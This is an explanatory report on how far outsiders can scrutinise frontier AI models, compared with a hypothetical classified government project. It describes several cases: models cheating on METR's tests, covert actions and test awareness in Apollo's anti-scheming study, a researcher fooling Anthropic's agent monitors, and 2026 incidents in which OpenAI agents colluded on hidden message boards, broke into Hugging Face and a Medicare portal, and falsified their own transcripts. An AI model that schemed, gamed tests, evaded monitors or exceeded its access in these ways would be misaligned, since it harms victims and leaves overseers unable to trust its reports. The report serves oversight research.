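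To find out why, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They named one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They also found that further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

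Betley and colleagues could make the original discovery as paying customers, but explaining it in GPT-4o took deep access, which only OpenAI's staff had. Outsiders could use similar methods only on open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models and found that strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

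Training on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers derived from the documents did. Wang and colleagues had also seen only a limited effect from human-written data. Ordinary text may therefore be less dangerous than the artificial datasets used in most of these experiments. But Wang and colleagues also trained models that cheated on real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

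The basic result has held up in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on the original insecure code, and matched copies on secure code with the same recipe. Alignment scores fell in all four models after the insecure training. The test was small, with eight questions and 30 answers to each, but a fluke is unlikely because the result was the same for models from different developers.

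An OpenAI employee could have run the original experiment just as cheaply, but would have needed a reason to ask a model trained on bad code about unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues credit the discovery to the outsiders. Staff on a classified project could still learn from the outsiders' work, but the project would lose outside tests of its own models. The jump from about 20% on GPT-4o to about 50% on GPT-4.1 suggests that results from one model can be a poor guide to the next.

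### Cheating in METR's tests

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

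The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it packed attacks into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

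| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other test scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A company could have made the model look ordinary or extraordinary by publishing only one of the three numbers.

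For this evaluation OpenAI gave METR early access to the model, along with a version without safeguards, raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire. METR could probably have seen some of the cheating with black-box access, because it controlled the test environment and could inspect what the model submitted. But it could learn about the model's misbehaviour inside OpenAI only from the company. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

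METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to see, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It would worry more if future models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to evade detection. A test shortly before release can't establish whether a model really behaves better or just hides its bad behaviour. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

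The contract also required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve METR's report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### Covert behaviour and awareness of tests

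Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Its *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint project with OpenAI on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The tests put a model in a situation where secretly breaking a rule would help it reach a goal, but did not tell it to break the rule. Apollo saw models lie, sabotage useful work and deliberately underperform, and also found covert behaviour in models from Google, Anthropic and xAI.

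The two organisations then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. On 26 tests that differed from the training situations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. The tests deliberately gave the models a reason to misbehave, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use.

Part of the improvement may not be real. After the training, the models more often reasoned that they were probably in a test. The share of samples with such reasoning rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that this reasoning made it less likely to act covertly. The training may therefore have partly taught the models to behave well when they suspected a test.

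This awareness also grew without any training against scheming. In a separate OpenAI training run intended only to improve the model's abilities, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. If that continues, good results in safety tests will become harder to interpret.

Apollo needed the raw reasoning traces, specially trained versions of the models and copies saved at different points in training. A tester with black-box access would have seen covert actions almost disappear and might have reported a success. OpenAI acknowledges that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' awareness of the tests may have affected the results. Still, the traces were sometimes many pages long and oddly worded, so it could be hard to identify a single reason for an action.

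Researchers in the project also trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the training against scheming. The model mostly stopped the sabotage, but further red-teaming found cases where it still pursued the hidden goal. Outsiders can't train a flaw into a closed model and then try to remove it unless the developer cooperates.

In July 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators should examine the training process as well as the finished model, including the tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. In a separate paper it asked for access to model internals, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity, which supports the request. Apollo plans to offer training assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers accepted the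 idea, but its results with OpenAI are a good reason to think that examining the finished model is not enough.

### A look at the companies' internal models

The broadest access so far went to METR in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

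One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that watches its agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR expected current models to find the same attack very difficult, because they do their hardest thinking in text that a company can read.

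No ordinary user could have done this work. It is the best evidence that a few people with deep access can answer questions that many users without it can't. A classified project could in principle give vetted testers the same access.

Publication is harder to reproduce. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details about itself. METR promised to mention removals only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they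 need its evaluation.

### How limited present scrutiny is

METR and Apollo had unusually good access, since most evaluators test models as ordinary customers do. But even they depend on the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can subtly pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it accepts access and free use of the models from the companies it examines. It has also evaluated some released models without the developer's involvement, including DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company.

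Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can learn. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In a week, a tester can try existing methods and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design a new test or repeat one that failed. But a longer window may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

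Some companies also decline to rule out training on an evaluator's test questions, which could inflate later results. Evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist groups and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the field as "relatively nascent" and says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

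Independent experts do not routinely inspect every important model now, and a classified project's cleared testers might even get more time and deeper access than METR usually does. But outsiders would lose the work they can do without an invitation, such as fine-tuning a model through a paid service, repeating someone else's experiment or publishing a result the developer dislikes.

### Models that stay inside the companies

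Even those freedoms begin only when a company releases a model. Developers normally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months first. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

Some models may never be released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased system called "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have built it for specialised internal tasks or may consider it too dangerous to release. Outsiders can read about the model because Anthropic reported on it, but they can't check the score.

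The internal versions can also be riskier than the products the public tests. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and more permissions. An internal research agent might be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start a new training run. A customer's chatbot can't do these things, so testing it reveals little about whether the agent would misuse those abilities.

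Models used only inside a company don't generate the user complaints, research papers and press coverage that released models do, whether or not their developers want to discuss them. Regulators therefore can't independently work out which internal systems exist or what they do. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because officials need information to know what to demand but can get it only by demanding it.

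New laws only partly fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, but as of January 2026 they left key terms such as "extensively" undefined. They require confidential summaries of the risks rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for independently verifying company reports. A proposed federal law would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but regulators would first need to know which company to ask.

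*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is responsible for them. Developers would publish some of this information and report some of it privately to regulators. These disclosures would help officials know what to ask about, but they would not let researchers test the models.

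In the weeks before its release, a company's newest model is almost as hidden from independent researchers as a classified one. The company's employees can speak about it without breaking secrecy law, though they may be breaking a contract. The larger difference is that most commercial models eventually reach people who can test them without permission, while a classified model might not for decades. That difference will shrink if companies keep more of their best models for their own use.

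## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: who noticed and who told the public

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing by their developers. Some ran on internal models that no outsider could have tested beforehand. These incidents are the nearest available evidence of what a closed project's agents might do and who would find out.

Two of the break-ins are well documented, and OpenAI's agents carried out both. In June, one agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages about that case. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on that attack. The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

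| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 19 (June 18 in the US) |
| Victim notices | By July 13, through its own monitoring (2 days) | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connects its agents to it | July 20 (9 days) | By August 12 (54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 (9 days) | September 10 (83 days) |
| Public hears of the break-in | July 16, from Hugging Face (5 days) | By September 24, from the Prime Minister (97 days) |
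| Public hears of OpenAI's role | July 21, from OpenAI (10 days) | By September 24, from the Prime Minister (97 days) |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several warning signs. It cut off the attackers on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model the agents were using.

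Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download, on their own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate some agents in a hacking test. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company identified the culprit until they compared records.

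The alert that started this search came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them with the break-in.

OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring had partly worked, but the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood how serious the agents' communication was.

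In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) presented the episode as a partnership. It credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack but also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called this "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (The National, 2026). In her account, Hugging Face had caught an attacker and found out that it was OpenAI.

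Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise said OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI already knew. OpenAI's dates largely support this account, since it linked the attack to its agents a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. But Gebru gives Hugging Face slightly too much credit, because Hugging Face's first disclosure shows it hadn't identified OpenAI by itself.

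Hugging Face, the victim, also published details sooner than OpenAI. By July 29, it had released an in-depth report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full report on August 26, 36 days after its first announcement.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI, and the paper describes their terms and findings.

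OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

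OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune (2026). The investigation independently described how the agents used it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

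The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Developers rely on these transcripts to reconstruct what an agent did, so this matters for any project that plans to supervise its agents by reading their logs.

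OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions. The excluded subjects included:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems;
- whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were adequate.

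The public therefore has no independent account of why staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. The investigators also couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to retrieve the data they requested. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected and supplied about 285 transcripts. It provided a much broader set for the third, after the investigators pointed out the gaps. They estimated that they eventually received records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

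Some evidence may also have changed before anyone copied it. Agents had gained administrator access to the relevant systems by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, but couldn't rule it out.

Three people working all six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't be sure that it hadn't deliberately misled them.

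OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from cases they mention. But they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

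METR has said that a fuller inquiry would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR and Redwood's work was still much better than having only OpenAI's account. OpenAI improved it by inviting them back twice, but each extension depended on OpenAI's consent.

### The Medicare portal

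The Medicare breach was smaller, and apparently nobody in Australia noticed it. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into the statistics portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Hugging Face's alertness may therefore have helped expose a break-in that happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face.

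OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, so it waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on September 19.

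Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the government received formal notice.

Officials were also concerned about publicity. On September 18 a minister's adviser asked whether OpenAI planned to disclose the breach. According to Information Age, the agency's security chief later replied that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials had practical reasons to investigate before an announcement, but for about two weeks the company and at least part of the government knew about the breach while the public did not.

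Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

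Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training. This had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The improvement shows that the earlier delay was technically avoidable, but it came only after a public scandal, and the 48-hour figure is OpenAI's own.

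### A hijacked wiki and other developers' breaches

Two independent researchers who weren't victims exposed another case. OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board where they swapped tips on cheating in tests, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers found two months of this activity by searching the web, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

Insurance Business writes that none of OpenAI's monitoring had caught the wiki incident. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. If Reuters was right, OpenAI had found the problem and kept it quiet. The Next Web adds that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents doesn't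 clearly fit either category.

By September 18 OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents. According to news coverage quoted by the Australian adviser, the company planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. If the limit of twelve business days had applied to the Medicare breach from August 12, the public would have heard about it by August 28, 13 days before OpenAI emailed the victim.

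In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The timing suggests that one public case encouraged others to check their records or to disclose what they already knew, but it doesn't show which. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites, a claim the committee largely had to take on trust.

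### What the Australian inquiries made public

Australia's government ran its own review alongside the parliamentary inquiry. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported the review's launch on September 24. The Prime Minister's department led it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had suffered the breach.

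On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is that the government consider requiring developers to report AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline. Developers do not yet have a legal duty to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

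The government also plans a regulator that could penalise developers and test models independently. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection, according to Head Topics. The federal police had opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Parliament obtained much of the detailed timeline. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and the responsible minister tabled it on November 23. The papers show delays on both sides, including the days OpenAI's email spent passing through Services Australia before senior ministers heard of it. They show much less about what happened inside OpenAI between June and September, because they came from the government.

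### How far the evidence carries over to a secret project

Outside testing of the models uncovered none of these break-ins. They show how victims and publicity can provide some scrutiny when outsiders lack access to a model. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers no matter who built the agent, so Hugging Face would probably have noticed the same attack from a classified project.

It was also an unusually conspicuous attack on a company with good defences. A single agent briefly broke into the Medicare portal, and the portal's operators missed it. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It is unclear how many had already noticed something, and there may be other incidents that neither OpenAI nor the affected organisations have found or published.

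A victim that notices a break-in may still not learn who was responsible. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence but didn't connect the break-in to OpenAI until OpenAI called. Staff on a classified project might need official permission to call a victim.

Running its tests in isolation might not spare a secret project the problem, since OpenAI had meant to isolate its hacking tests too. The project could search its own records for break-ins, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, which a government could afford. But OpenAI's leaders expanded their review after a victim went public, and a secret project's leaders might never face that pressure.

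## What a classified project would leave visible

What outsiders could still learn about a state project depends on what the government keeps secret. It could classify the research and still sell the finished models to the public. It could offer the models only to people it has vetted, such as staff at other agencies and selected companies. Or it could classify everything, perhaps including the existence of a particular model.

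### Three degrees of secrecy

Each entry in the table covers whether the fault would arise, who could find it and who could say so.

| Finding | Secret research, public products | Vetted users only | Everything classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection | Arise as now. Anyone with an account can find and publish them. | Arise, though vetting keeps out many attackers. Users can find them but may have agreed not to publish. | Prompt injection still arises. Cleared testers can find it but can't publish it. |
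| Faults seen in mass use, such as flattery | Arise as now. Ordinary users can notice and complain in public. | Rare ones may never appear among so few users. Those who notice may have to complain in private. | Most harm to consumers doesn't arise, but staff may still get flattering answers. Only they can notice. |
| Scientific discoveries, such as emergent misalignment | The effects exist. Outsiders can find and publish whatever queries or fine-tuning reveal. | The effects exist. A vetted academic might find them but need permission to publish. | The effects exist. Staff may find them in secret, and outsiders can find them only in other models. |
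| Harm to third parties, such as break-ins | Arises, including from unreleased models. Victims can notice and speak. | Arises in the same way, because it depends on what the agents can reach. | Arises if agents escape isolation. Victims can describe the damage but may never learn the cause. |

If a classified project still released public products, much of the present outside scrutiny could continue. The agent contests needed hundreds of people who could query the models, and the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment needed only a paid fine-tuning service. A government project would have to choose to offer such a service. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them.

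Outsiders still could not examine the project's internal models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so outsiders could not have found that model's faults by testing OpenAI's products. Selling access also makes secrets harder to keep, since researchers have extracted training data and part of a model's design through ordinary interfaces. A government that classified its training methods might therefore restrict the products too.

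The largest loss of outside scrutiny probably comes when a project stops serving the public and admits only vetted users, because that excludes everyone who can test a model without asking permission. A fully classified project could still hire skilled attackers and give them deep access. Compared with a project that had vetted users, it would mainly lose the attackers' independence and any chance of their publishing.

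If everything were classified, losing outside scrutiny would matter least for consumer harms, many of which would never happen, and more for scientific discoveries. Outsiders could still study open-weight and commercial models, but results vary so much between models that somebody would have to repeat the work on the project's own models.

### What the public could request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It doesn't apply to private companies, so nobody can use it today to make OpenAI release its test results. If the government ran the project, the act would cover such records, but most of them would be exempt. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1* that agencies may withhold information that an executive order authorises them to keep secret, if it is "in fact properly classified".

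That condition lets a judge check the agency's decision, but judges usually give great weight to the agency's written explanation. The person making the request also has to argue about a document they haven't read. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist.

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) also lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and they consider each document separately. They may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together the facts reveal something sensitive, so an employee who listed minor, unclassified failures to show a pattern might produce a classified document.

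Some of this secrecy could already affect tests of private models. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

### What staff could say

Many people with clearances must sign a non-disclosure agreement and also submit their writings to the government for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it. He had to give up his earnings from the book, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained secrets. A researcher who leaves a classified AI project could have to submit even a general paper on AI safety for the same review.

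When staff challenge a classification internally, the 2009 order requires agencies to protect them from retribution, offer an impartial review and tell them of their right to appeal to a panel outside the agency. But this procedure doesn't cover documents that staff must submit for review before publication, so it is little help to an author who wants to publish a finding.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) describes criminal, civil and administrative penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Under the Espionage Act, someone who gives national defence information to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. The staff who told the New York Times about OpenAI's handling of the flattering update risked their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit, but staff on a classified project would risk prison for a similar disclosure.

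Whistleblowers can legally take their concerns only as far as Congress. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, for a total of three weeks, which would be faster than in the Medicare case.

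An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Many worries about an AI system would not fit clearly into either category. The AI Futures Project expects staff to argue over whether to take a system's complaints of mistreatment seriously, and whether to retrain a model whose research reaches politically inconvenient conclusions. An inspector general could reasonably treat either as a policy disagreement. The route is therefore better suited to an employee with proof of a cover-up than to one who thinks the leadership has misjudged a risk.

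### What Congress would hear

The law sometimes allows the government to brief only two members of each defence committee. It also lets a president limit notice of covert action to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. A classified AI project might not count as covert action, but these rules show how few members of Congress the government is sometimes required to inform.

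Members who receive such a briefing may be unable to judge what they are told. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret programme of surveillance inside the United States. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. The public saw the letter only after the New York Times exposed the surveillance in December 2005.

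A briefing on whether an AI system hides its intentions would be at least as technical. Congress could ask for more expert help when it funded the project, such as the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Once the project existed, members who disliked the arrangement would have trouble explaining why in public.

### A ban on hiding mistakes, and how officials got round it

Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, as did the White House's 1982 order on classified information. The history of American radiation research shows what officials did before such a rule existed and why the rule may not be enough.

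In the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body distributes and excretes it. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later used government files to reconstruct how the results stayed secret. According to the committee's *ACHRE Report* (1995), in December 1946 a former deputy medical director of the project recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it revealed only what the rules allowed.

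The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb programme the next month and soon overruled him. In February 1947, one of its declassification officers warned that the report's coldly scientific tone would have a very poor effect on the public. He added that the government had exposed itself to a "devastating lawsuit" unless the patients' consent was on record.

Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general instruction on April 17, 1947. His memo asked officials not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such work as secret, as Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports. In July, a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the lab's biology and health directors thought releasing the plutonium reports would not harm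 the national interest, but the AEC still refused to release them.

Later in 1947, the AEC required that future experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and have their written informed consent. It would declassify only those past experiments that had met the same conditions. The plutonium injections had met neither, so the AEC now had another reason for keeping them secret. In April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff were still reviewing medical reports before declassification, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

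None of this clearly broke the secrecy rules of the time. *Army Regulation 380-5*, a copy of which the CIA released in 1999, allowed the label "Confidential" for matters that did not endanger national security but might harm the government's interest or prestige. President Truman did not limit classification to national security until 1951. So the 1947 memo is evidence of what officials wanted to hide, but not evidence that they broke a ban like today's.

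Formal secrecy became rarer. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found very few cases after about 1950 in which agencies classified the existence of human radiation research. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers reported that less than 5% of its medical programme was classified. The committee also heard the objection that little had been secret, because medical journals and even the popular press had described some of the experiments at the time.

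But officials also withheld information without classifying it. They told researchers to keep some unclassified material from the press and the public. Researchers who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout used a cover story. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to keep details of the plutonium injections secret. A ban on improper classification can't prevent this kind of withholding.

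Officials may also sincerely confuse embarrassment with danger. The committee noticed that Haywood's memo called for the label "Secret", a higher level than the rules provided for matters of prestige. It thought that some officials might have believed a hostile public would itself endanger national security. In an AI project, an official might think that news of a serious fault would lead Congress to cut funding and let China take the lead, and so classify the report in good faith. The official would usually have a legitimate reason too, because a report on a model's fault also describes a vulnerability that an enemy could exploit.

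### What secret programmes have caught by themselves

The Manhattan Project also shows that careful people can find problems without public help. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this was extremely unlikely because the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it.

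A secret Los Alamos report by Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in 1946, a year after the first test. It reached the same conclusion, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The project had identified the most extreme risk it could think of, let its experts argue and got the right answer. The case is still weaker evidence than it first appears, because the danger didn't exist, and if the physicists had missed a real one, nobody would have survived to record the mistake.

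In 1954, American bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Only the secret programme's own experts had the chance to catch the mistake, though an outside physicist might have made it too.

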